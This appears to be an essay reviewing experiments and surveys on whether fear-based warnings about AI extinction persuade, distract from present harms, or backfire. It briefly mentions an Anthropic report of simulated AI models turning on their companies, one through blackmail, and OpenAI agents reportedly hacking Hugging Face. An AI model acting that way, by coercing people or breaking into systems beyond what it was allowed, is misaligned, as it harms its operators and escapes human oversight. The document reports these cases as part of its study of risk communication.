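*Are Fear Campaigns Effective for Increasing Adherence to COVID-Related Mitigation Measures?* reports an experiment with about 370 people, some of whom read a more threatening article than others. The more threatening article made almost no difference to people's intentions to follow health advice. But it raised their sense of threat by only about a tenth of the usual spread between people, so the experiment was a weak test of whether fear persuades. Most people had presumably made up their minds about the virus by then.

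A third experiment casts some doubt on the standard advice to add a remedy. Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021), in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, randomly gave 230 people, mostly in Mexico, one of three versions of a Red Cross health course. One version covered only the dangers of smoking, drinking, poor diet and inactivity. The other two also explained how to change, one before the dangers and one after. People's intention to change did not differ significantly between the versions. The researchers had recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a small one.

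### When people push back

Warnings can also provoke reactance by seeming to threaten people's freedom to choose. A smoker who feels ordered to quit may get angry and light a cigarette to prove that the decision is still his. More often, people argue with the message or accuse its author of manipulating them. Witte counts reactance as a way of controlling fear. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), her later review with Allen, found that fear appeals provoke both protective action and defensive responses such as reactance.

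A warning that annoys people may still persuade them. Moussaoui and colleagues cite a study of cigarette warnings in four countries, in which smokers who felt more reactance were slightly more likely to try to quit. Perhaps these were the smokers who had absorbed the warning. In *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018) argue, partly from their own research, that picture warnings reduce smoking overall, despite any resentment they cause.

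Most AI risk campaigns aim to restrict a few companies and would take little freedom from ordinary citizens. That should limit reactance among the public, though less so among people who build AI or depend on it for their work.

A campaign may also want to make people angry. Witte lists "angry protests" by people who live next to a nuclear reactor as an example of reactance, and therefore as a failure to deal with the danger. She was writing for officials who wanted to prevent outrage. But residents who want a reactor closed, like citizens who want to stop superintelligence, have few better options than protest. Her distinction between controlling danger and controlling fear works well for dangers people can reduce themselves, such as by wearing sunscreen, but poorly for those that only governments can remove. For an AI campaign, it matters whether people are angry at the companies or at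 the campaigners.

### Can a message be too frightening?

Few claims, if any, are more frightening than that everyone will die. Tannenbaum's team found 21 samples in which researchers compared a highly frightening message with a moderately frightening one. The difference in persuasion was −0.05 (interval −0.34 to 0.24), so extra fear seems to add nothing, though the interval is wide enough to allow for some harm. Bigsby and Albarracín also mention newer experiments that track changes within the same person, in which persuasion rises with fear up to a point and then falls. This is closer to what we would expect from Witte's critical point.

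Researchers have also applied terror management theory, which concerns how people respond to reminders of death, to messages about AI. According to the theory, people defend themselves against these reminders in two stages. At first they push the thought away, for example by disputing the information. Later they look for ways to feel better about themselves. If this is right, mentioning death should help a fear appeal that recommends something good for self-esteem, such as getting fit, and hurt one that asks people to give up a source of self-esteem, such as a tan. Fear appeals that mention death should also work better after a delay than straight away.

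The 2015 meta-analysis did not support any of these predictions. In 89 of its 248 samples, people had received a message containing the word "death". Such messages still persuaded people on the same day (d = 0.16), when the first line of defence was predicted to be strongest.

The theory hasn't been refuted, though, because several estimates lean the way it predicts. When a message asked people to give up a source of self-esteem, the average effect was −0.11 if it mentioned death and 0.48 if it didn't. The first figure comes from 18 samples and the second from six, and their confidence intervals overlap. Still, −0.11 is the only negative average among the types of message, behaviour and audience that the researchers compared. If this effect is real, AI developers may be the people most likely to react badly to an AI extinction warning, since it asks them to give up work they are proud of.

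### From sunscreen to treaties

Nearly all of this evidence concerns problems unlike AI risk. Among the samples in the 2015 analysis that researchers could classify by topic and timing, about four in five concerned health, and about four in five measured the outcome on the day people saw the message. An AI campaign needs people to still care months later, when a bill comes to a vote.

Only 13 samples dealt with the environment or society. Their average effect was 0.24, close to the overall figure, but the interval ran from 0.02 to 0.45. In Bigsby and Albarracín's analysis, environmental topics had the weakest effect of the ten categories, at 0.06, compared with 0.55 for cancer. The environmental figure comes from only 11 comparisons, but it is a reason to expect frightening messages to be less effective when the danger is shared.

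A letter about superintelligence helps only if many other people write too, politicians respond, and other countries agree to similar limits. Readers can doubt any of these steps, so it is much harder to convince them that a letter will work than that sunscreen will.

Researchers who study protest therefore separate several beliefs that health research tends to combine. *Social movements and collective behavior* defines group efficacy as the belief that a group can solve its problems by working together, and political efficacy as the belief that political action can influence the political process. It cites earlier work that identified perceived efficacy as a main predictor of collective action. Participative efficacy is the belief that one's own contribution matters. Someone who is sure that a march will succeed can lack this belief and stay at home because they expect it to succeed without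 them.

Fear without these beliefs may not lead people to act. In a study reported in *The horror of today and the terror of tomorrow*, participants rated the future existential risk from climate change at 4.50 on average, on a scale with a midpoint of 3, but their willingness to join collective action on climate averaged 3.13, barely above the midpoint. *Outcome expectancies moderate the association between worry about climate change* reports that the link between worrying about climate change and saving energy at home depends on whether people expect their efforts to make a difference.

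Direct evidence on fear and political action is sparse and inconsistent. *What motivates people to defend science*, a study of people who had signed up for updates from the 2017 March for Science, cites earlier research that linked fear to less participation in political campaigns but more of some other activities, such as talking to people about voting. Another study it cites found that people who believed climate action works tended to be less afraid if they were liberal or moderate, but more afraid if they were conservative. These are correlations, and causation could run in either direction. For example, taking part in a movement may convince people that it can win.

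The conditional pledge to march in Washington is an unusual attempt to solve the efficacy problem, because people who sign it don't risk joining a march that too few others attend. But it can't reassure anyone who doubts that even a huge march would lead to a treaty.

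## What do messages about AI risk do to the people who see them?

Messages about AI risk usually make people more worried about AI, at least in the minutes after they read or hear them. In none of the main experiments did a warning make its audience less concerned on average. But worry is only a step towards what most campaigns want, and many researchers stopped there. They didn't ask whether readers thought anything could still be done, or whether readers now wanted their own country to get ahead. (Other researchers have tested messages about rivalry with China.)

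### Do extinction headlines distract from present harms?

Critics often accuse AI risk campaigners of drawing attention away from harm that AI already does, such as biased decisions, misinformation and deepfake pornography. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender made this case in a 2023 Scientific American article with the phrase "end-of-humanity hype" in its headline. Some critics add that the distraction suits technology companies. If campaigns do distract people in this way, they backfire only when the campaigners also want action on present harms.

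The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this "distraction hypothesis" in three online experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses and methods beforehand.

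The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups each saw five news headlines with short opening texts. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group, a control, saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

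Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table gives the effects of the extinction headlines. A dash means the article reports no estimate.

| What participants rated | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause a catastrophe (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
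| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

"Significant" here means significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers tested 69 hypotheses, so without the correction, three or four results would appear significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

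The extinction headlines made readers rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If most readers had rejected the warning and become more skeptical of the risk, this figure would have been negative.

If extinction headlines distract individual readers from present harms at all, they do so very slightly. The only hint of distraction is the −0.42 in the second experiment, where people who saw extinction headlines thought present harms would matter less. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction and did not recur in the larger third experiment. The third experiment's result was +0.11, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, judging by its P value. A simple average of the two results is about −0.15 on a ten-point scale.

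Hoes described the result more carefully than the article's title does. She said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, goes further and argues that worries about AI generally add to one another. The evidence for this stronger claim is thin. The first experiment fits it, because the extinction headlines also made AI seem more capable of present harms, but the increase in the third experiment was smaller and could be due to chance.

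Experiments on individuals also cannot show how messages about AI risk affect research budgets or parliamentary time. A committee with time for one hearing has to choose between present harms and extinction, even if its members worry about both. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is sceptical that talk of extinction diverts funding and attention from present harms. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the hype and investment around AI than talk of extinction, which one form of the argument blames. The two causes may not compete either, because regulating present harms could also reduce the risk of extinction.

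Hoes and Gilardi could have detected dismissal and distraction, but not fatalism or racing, which they didn't ask about. Their earlier experiments included questions on petitions and AI policy, which are closer to what campaigns want, but the article gives no results for those questions.

### Eight pages of warnings

Reading five headlines is limited exposure. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave Americans seven or eight pages to read. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as by saying that a model "thinks", changes readers' views, and found little or no effect.

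They also gave 100 people a "Doomsday" packet to check that a single reading session could change anyone's views. The packet contained extracts from a Center for AI Safety overview of catastrophic risks, a New York Times article on Hinton's departure from Google, and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models turned against the companies using them, in one case through blackmail. Ninety-seven of the readers passed a comprehension test and stayed in the analysis.

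After reading, these people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. Hou and colleagues express the strength of the evidence as a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data are if views changed than if they did not. It was about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing.

These figures compare readers with their own earlier answers. Readers of the other four packets, which explained chatbots or recommendation systems in a neutral tone, can serve as a rough control group. The table shows the average change on five-point scales.

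| Outcome | "Doomsday" packet | The four neutral packets |
|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | −0.40 | +0.05 to +0.13 |
| Safety testing works | −0.32 | +0.13 to +0.27 |
| Humans may lose control of AI | −0.14 | −0.75 to −0.29 |

The warnings in the last row seem to have raised worry about losing control of AI, although the drop in agreement looks like a backfire. After reading eight pages of warnings, people agreed slightly less than before that humans may lose control of AI. But the researchers asked different questions the second time, to avoid repetition, and some of the new ones made stronger claims, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement fell in every group, and it fell least among people who had read the warnings. They ended up between 0.15 and 0.6 points more worried about losing control than the neutral groups, though this comparison is imperfect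 because neutral articles can change views too.

Lower confidence in safety testing can help or hurt a campaign, depending on the remedy it proposes. Someone who thinks testing can't make AI safe has more reason to support ControlAI's ban. But a campaign for mandatory safety tests would have undermined belief in its own solution, and under Witte's model, fear without a credible solution can backfire. The questionnaire could reveal dismissal and this loss of response efficacy, but it had no questions about policy, personal action or racing.

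### Do warnings change what people want governments to do?

Researchers did ask about policy in a larger experiment from May 2024. They randomly assigned about 3,000 Americans to read a mock news article on AI's benefits, a similar article on its risks, or only a one-sentence definition of AI. The article on risks was about 400 words long and covered everyday matters such as jobs, health care, public safety and education. One of its warnings was that students might no longer learn to write.

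People who read about the risks supported further development of AI 0.67 points less than the control group did, on a seven-point scale. They also rated federal regulation 0.21 points more important. Both changes are in the direction most campaigns want. The article on benefits had a weaker effect, raising support for development by 0.24 points with no significant effect on views of regulation.

The warning's one side effect was to make readers less inclined to think that science can overcome almost any problem and more inclined to think that it creates new ones (a shift of 0.22 points). This might concern campaigners who rely on scientists' authority, although a person can doubt that technology solves everything and still trust the scientists who agree.

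The study may also have missed some backfire because the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, a rule that didn't apply to the control group. People who quickly click past a warning are the most likely to dismiss it, so the results show only how the warning affected people who spent at least 30 seconds on it.

An earlier American experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, used a message closer to an extinction warning, a single sentence that mentioned many dangers and added that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Of the people who read it, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no message and 59% of those who read a sentence about social progress. Pictures of menacing film robots made no difference. The three-point gap is too small to support a firm conclusion, but it gives no sign of a backfire.

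In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report a preregistered experiment with 2,142 Americans in which good news about AI's environmental impact reduced support for regulation. If warnings about AI commonly had the same effect, researchers should be able to detect it with similar questions.

Lower support for AI development is also some evidence that the messages don't create widespread enthusiasm for an AI race. It isn't conclusive, because someone can dislike AI and still want their own country to have it first.

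### Studies with weaker comparisons

On 11 March 2026, Soares presented the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed an anonymous survey before and after the event.

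*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) found that participants' mean estimate of existential risk if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from 50.5% to 56.9% after the event. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because participants chose between seven ranges, and those figures are the midpoints of the 40–60% and 60–80% ranges.

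Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate, and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Two people are far too few to establish that there is a backfire effect among experts, but campaigners who address specialists should watch for one.

The lack of a control group is less serious here than it would be for a campaign lasting months, since little else could have changed people's minds that evening. A bigger problem is that the participants had chosen to attend a talk about a book with an alarming title. Of these people, 93% already agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. Forty people answered the first survey but not the second, and if some of them left in annoyance, the researchers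 missed the reaction that matters here. Others may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who was also one of the two researchers.

Another team gave short stories about AI risks to 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. The risks included biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and chemical weapons. Each story came in two versions, one about an individual victim and one with statistics about the scale of the problem. Concern rose after either version, but rose more after the stories about a victim, which readers also found more vivid.

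Comparing the two versions was a sound way to test which worked better. The overall rise in concern is less certain because it comes from before-and-after answers. A large drop in concern would have shown up, but the team did not measure views on policy or willingness to act.

Messages about individual victims have an advantage that extinction campaigns can't easily use, because none of the billions of deaths they warn about has happened. But a fictional victim may be enough, since the most compelling story was an invented one about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed.

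Political consultants often use dial tests, in which people listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part. The research firm Engagious ran two rounds of these tests in July and August 2026, with groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with the story of OpenAI's agents hacking Hugging Face. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and talk of catastrophe no longer struck them as fearmongering.

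Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) credits the incident with a "sizable persuasive effect", but gives neither scores nor the number of participants. The firm also made other changes to the script that could have helped. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users did not believe about themselves, and openly acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction.

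One advantage of focus groups over surveys is that people can raise objections nobody thought to ask about. Some conservative men said that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of them favoured a binding international agreement, so they did not necessarily want an AI race with China.

### Why a ranking cannot reveal a backfire

The Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). It wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

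Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the participant picked the ones that gave the strongest and weakest reasons to act, for example by signing a petition. Jobs ranked first and children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

A hypothetical example shows what this method leaves out. A campaign has four groups of 1,000 people. It sends one group a message about jobs, one a message about children and one a message about extinction, and it sends the fourth nothing. The table shows how many people in each group write to their representative in three possible scenarios.

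| | No message | Extinction | Children | Jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message helps | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
| Only the extinction message does harm | 20 | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Every message does harm | 20 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

If people know exactly which messages move them, a forced ranking gives the same result in all three worlds, with jobs first, children second and extinction last. The ranking can't be used to distinguish the worlds because "no message" is never an option. In Seismic's test, a negative score means that people picked a message as the weakest more often than as the strongest. It doesn't mean that the message put anyone off.

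Trippenbach and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that existential risk "is not an effective theme" for engaging the public. Their test shows only that Americans preferred the other messages, and it could not have detected a backfire of any kind.

Even the ranking of themes depends on the few messages tested. One unpopular message, about a chatbot that seemed a good therapist until its user began to doubt reality, lowered the average for mental health. A different set of three extinction messages might have done better or worse. The most popular theme also may not produce the most political action. In Seismic's focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, and rarely connected the problem to politics.

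### Should campaigns lead with extinction, or with jobs and children?

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigns should start with jobs and children. They argue that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything they have experienced, but they acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The claim about death is weaker than it sounds, since Tannenbaum and her co-authors found that messages containing the word "death" still persuade.

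In their search data, Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low from 2021 to 2025, even after the 2023 extinction statement. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025 after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. Searching for a topic takes much less commitment than campaigning on it, but the contrast suggests that one family's story can prompt interest in regulation that years of extinction warnings did not.

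They also expect laws that start with protecting children to have wider benefits, because compulsory testing before release, independent audits and legal liability would all help against catastrophic risks too. But they concede that lawmakers might stop at parental controls, or that opponents might dismiss the whole campaign as a moral panic.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) also recommends talking about concrete present harms, but with the different goal of getting the public to understand bias in AI and support regulation of it. The institute's *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes interviews, focus groups and survey experiments with 8,255 Americans between December 2022 and August 2024. When researchers told participants that AI processes data and is not conscious, some who had feared that it would take over were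 reassured and began to talk about how people could control it.

This was a success for the institute, but the same reaction would count as dismissal for MIRI, because its warning does not depend on AI being conscious. But the participants also came away with a sense that people can influence AI, and extinction campaigns badly need their audiences to feel that.

The best argument for talking about extinction is that some policies make little sense without it. Parents who worry about chatbots can get what they want from a child safety law, and workers who worry about their jobs might accept money for retraining. Neither group has an obvious reason to demand an international ban on superintelligence. Campaigners who fear extinction but talk only about jobs also risk looking dishonest when the public finds out. The experiments give them little reason to hide that fear, since Hoes and Gilardi's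 extinction headlines raised concern about catastrophe with little or no drop in concern about present harms.

Campaigns for milder policies could probably leave out the extinction argument. Participants in Engagious's first round supported six proposed measures, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for a treaty, however, has to explain that argument at some point.

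Engagious recommends a compromise that starts with present problems, then discusses the Hugging Face incident and ends with catastrophe. Before testing, the firm expected this order to build credibility. But it did not test the reverse order, so its results cannot show whether starting with jobs and children made the later warning more persuasive.

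## Do warnings lead people to dismiss AI risk or those who warn of it?

Unwelcome arguments seldom harden people's views, and there is little evidence that warnings about AI make people dismiss the danger. The people who give the warnings are more likely to be dismissed than the danger itself. Audiences may suspect them of advertising, remember predictions that failed, or associate them with violence, and opponents of regulation have an interest in encouraging all three reactions.

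### Do unwelcome arguments harden opinions?

The idea that warnings lead people to dismiss AI risk or those who warn of it owes much to experiments that the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler published in 2010. In the best-known experiment, 130 students read a mock news article in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. Some of them, chosen at random, also read that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction just before the invasion. Among the 33 conservatives, 64% of those who read this correction believed that Iraq had had the weapons, compared with 32% of those who did not. In another experiment, a correction about Bush's tax cuts had a similar effect on conservatives. Researchers came to call this effect the "backfire effect".

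The sample of 33 people was tiny, and the result did not hold when Nyhan and Reifler repeated the Iraq experiment a few months later with simpler wording. This time, the correction made conservatives less likely to believe Iraq had the weapons.

Larger tests have mostly found no backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people and tested corrections on 52 issues, including the polarised ones where a backfire seemed most likely, and none backfired. The Logic of Science's *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026) lists 15 studies that failed to find the effect. Nyhan has also changed his emphasis, arguing in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) that later research and media coverage exaggerated how general the backfire finding was, and that corrections usually make people's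 beliefs at least somewhat more accurate.

Poor survey questions may explain some of the apparent backfires. In *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) looked at how consistently people answer the same question when asked twice. If answers vary at random, some will shift in the wrong direction after any message.

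These studies corrected false beliefs, whereas AI risk campaigns mostly make arguments. In *Persuasion in Parallel*, which also covers arguments, Coppock (2021) finds that people with opposed views usually move in the same direction by a similar, small amount. In one experiment, some participants read a newspaper article by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a flat tax. Among people recruited online, it moved Republicans 1.13 points towards the proposal on a seven-point scale, and Democrats 0.54 points. Among Washington staffers, journalists, lawyers and other people close to policymaking, it moved Republicans 0.52 points and Democrats 0.29, though the shift among Democrats could be due to chance. Ten days later, the effect on these professionals had shrunk by more than half.

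If warnings about AI work the same way, a sceptic who reads one will usually end up slightly less sceptical, even if they think its author is a crank. Coppock suspects that earlier theorists confused people's feelings about a message with its effect on their opinions. Taylor Lorenz scorned Coxon's post, for example, but that doesn't show whether the post left her more or less worried about AI.

Coppock makes an exception for "group cues", messages about who supports a position. When Americans learn that Republicans in Congress back a bill, Republican voters usually support it more and Democratic voters support it less. A warning about AI could therefore turn some people against its message if they came to see it as a sign of belonging to a political camp.

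### A survey in which warnings seemed to backfire

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main round. It asked how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, showed each person one of eleven arguments, and then asked again.

In the first round, which showed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Those who lowered it often said they had found the argument fairly compelling. In the main round, which left out the counterarguments, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

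Chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 21 to 7 only about one time in 80. But people in the first round read an argument and the replies to it, and the replies may have persuaded them. To find out whether the warning itself did harm, researchers would have to assign people at random to four groups. One would read the warning, one the counterarguments, one both, and one would read nothing and answer the question twice.

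| Groups to compare | What a lower estimate of the risk in the first group would show |
|---|---|
| Warning alone, against nothing | The warning backfires by itself |
| Both texts, against nothing | A warning backfires if it provokes critics into replying |
| Both texts, against counterarguments alone | A warning backfires among people who would have heard the critics anyway |

The group that reads nothing is important because people's answers drift. Participants who used a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because they could not easily select the same number twice. One participant rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Even the modest rise in the main round is uncertain. About 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large roughly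 one time in fifteen.

One of the eleven texts, the control argument, claimed only that AI might contribute substantially to music production. But the researchers introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, so its readers also received a warning of sorts. Two of the real arguments did worse than the control at raising people's estimates.

The argument from expert opinion, which campaigners use constantly, performed worst. Participants read that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, such as 5%. Before they read anything, their median estimate was 11% and their average was 24%. As one reader pointed out in the comments, participants may have shifted towards the experts' number. Someone who went from 11% to 5% for that reason would have believed the warning completely. A campaign that quotes expert probabilities could therefore lower concern without anyone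 dismissing the warning.

At the Harvard event, estimates rose despite about 35 minutes of counterarguments. Kestin and Soares also found that the share who agreed that extinction risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%. The audience was far more sympathetic than AI Impacts' participants, but Soares could also answer each objection, while nobody answered the counterarguments in the survey. If his answers made the difference, debates are less risky for campaigners than warnings they publish and then don't defend.

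### Warnings that sound like advertising

Jacob Coxon's resignation post said "This is not a marketing stunt", a sentence that the critical essay *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes. Coxon evidently expected readers to suspect one. A company that says its product could end the world is also saying that the product is powerful, which may appeal to customers and investors.

AI companies might also warn of risk to bring about strict rules, which may burden small companies more than large ones. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulation that suited it.

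Such suspicion may explain why executives' warnings did not convince conservatives in Engagious' dial tests. That makes executives poor messengers for this audience, but the tests don't show that their warnings backfired, because Engagious did not compare hearing them with hearing no warning.

People who distrust AI companies can still believe that AI is dangerous. Someone may regard Altman's warnings as advertising but take Hinton's seriously because Hinton no longer works for Google. A warning from someone who resigns is harder to dismiss as marketing than a press release, because that person has given up a job.

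Duncan attacks the messengers on different grounds. Eight days after Coxon's post, he published a history of the community that formed around Yudkowsky. In it, he accuses the community of salvation stories, abusive experiments and race science. He thinks this history matters because the community's alumni now want the public to trust them about AI. Even if all his charges are fair, they don't settle whether superintelligence would be dangerous. But most people can't check the technical arguments themselves, so it is reasonable for them to care who is making them. People who issue warnings can therefore expect more scrutiny as their warnings attract more attention.

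Campaigners can also lose the trust of experts. A separate AI Impacts survey asked about 20,000 AI researchers to estimate the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Half of those who answered put it at 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective. If many other sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey overstates how worried researchers are, and campaigners who cite it give critics an easy objection.

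### Predictions that fail

Coxon also wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". If 2030 passes without a catastrophe, critics will surely quote him. He would not strictly have been wrong, because he wrote "could", but few people will remember that qualification.

In 2009 the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of tornado warnings had been false alarms. They estimated 12% to 29% more deaths where the false alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, probably because people who have sheltered for nothing are slower to shelter again.

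Tornado warnings are only loosely comparable to warnings about AI. People near a tornado learn within an hour or so whether the warning was right, and they may receive several warnings each year. Nobody will ever see an extinction warning confirmed, because no one would survive to see it. The public can only observe that the catastrophe has not happened yet. If a treaty prevented superintelligence, nobody could prove that it would have been dangerous, so a successful warning would look much the same as a mistaken one.

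Campaigners can avoid this problem by also predicting smaller events that people can check. The Hugging Face hack was one such event, and it seemed to make talk of catastrophe more credible in Engagious' tests. A campaign that had predicted such an incident would have gained still more from it. Vague warnings are safer for a campaigner's reputation than warnings that give a date, but they give people less reason to act soon.

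Committed supporters may be the last to notice a loss of public trust. Coppock quotes a claim from a classic 1956 study of a doomsday group that believers often emerge from a failed prophecy more convinced than before. He doubts that people generally respond to evidence this way. But if some activists do, the mood inside a campaign will be a poor guide to how much everyone else trusts it.

### Does violence discredit peaceful campaigners?

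In April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder and other crimes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). By July, violent threats against AI companies were rising, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (2026).

Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, describes the suspect's contact with two campaign groups. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years. None explicitly called for violence, though one read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He also joined the forum of Stop AI, a smaller group that uses civil disobedience, and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after being told that it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

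Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise anxious young people even when it doesn't call for violence. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) likewise urges campaigners to tone down their language. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause. He warns that ignoring their concerns can also cause resentment.

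AI enthusiasts, as well as campaigners, might make someone desperate. *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) reports the view that enthusiasts contribute to extremism by describing AI as disruptive and inevitable. If desperation is the cause, a campaign should be less dangerous when it offers people something peaceful and useful to do. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, gave this argument for continuing after the attack. One attack cannot settle which side is right, and the suspect's reading of campaigners' warnings does not show what he would have done without them.

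Violence is a terrible side effect even if it changes nobody's opinion of AI. If it also turned the public against peaceful campaigners or the rules they want, it would help make a campaign backfire. Researchers disagree about whether a movement's more extreme groups, known as its "radical flank", make moderates look reasonable by contrast or guilty by association.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this in two experiments with 2,772 people, one on animal rights and the other on climate change. Participants first read about a group whose tactics and demands the researchers varied at random, and then all read the same description of a second, moderate group.

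In the climate experiment, the first group either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at their employees' cars. Its goal was either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Support for the moderate group was 73.2 out of 100 when the first group used violent tactics, compared with 69.3 when it was peaceful (d = 0.14). Participants were also more willing to attend the moderate group's events or sign its petitions when the first group was violent. The animal rights experiment found an effect of the same size on support. The radical group's presence did not reduce support for the movement's broader aims in either experiment.

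The test statistics from the animal rights experiment imply that radical tactics lowered support for the radical group itself by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). A demand to end all human use of animals lowered it by about twice as much (d = 1.1), but had almost no effect on support for the moderate group.

Campaigns for a ban on superintelligence combine a radical demand with peaceful tactics. The experiments suggest that such a demand could lose MIRI or ControlAI some support without harming groups that ask for less. The loss may be smaller than in the experiment, because giving up meat would change most people's lives, whereas nobody yet relies on superintelligence.

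This offers little comfort about violence, for two reasons. Trying to set fire to a family's home is worse than throwing stones at cars. Participants also read about the two groups in quick succession, which Simpson and colleagues think strengthened the contrast between them. They expect moderates to benefit from publicly distancing themselves from radicals, as PauseAI did, and to suffer if opponents convince the public that the groups are the same.

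Surveys taken around disruptive protests in Britain also found little lasting damage. Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, commissioned three polls of about 2,000 people each before, during and after a wave of protests by the climate groups Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, and support for climate policies did not fall. *The impact of protest*, in The Ecologist, reports that Social Change Lab also found only a temporary backlash after the group Animal Rising protested at the 2023 Grand National horse race. The polls had no control group, so other news could have hidden a small effect, and these protests were disruptive but did not involve murder.

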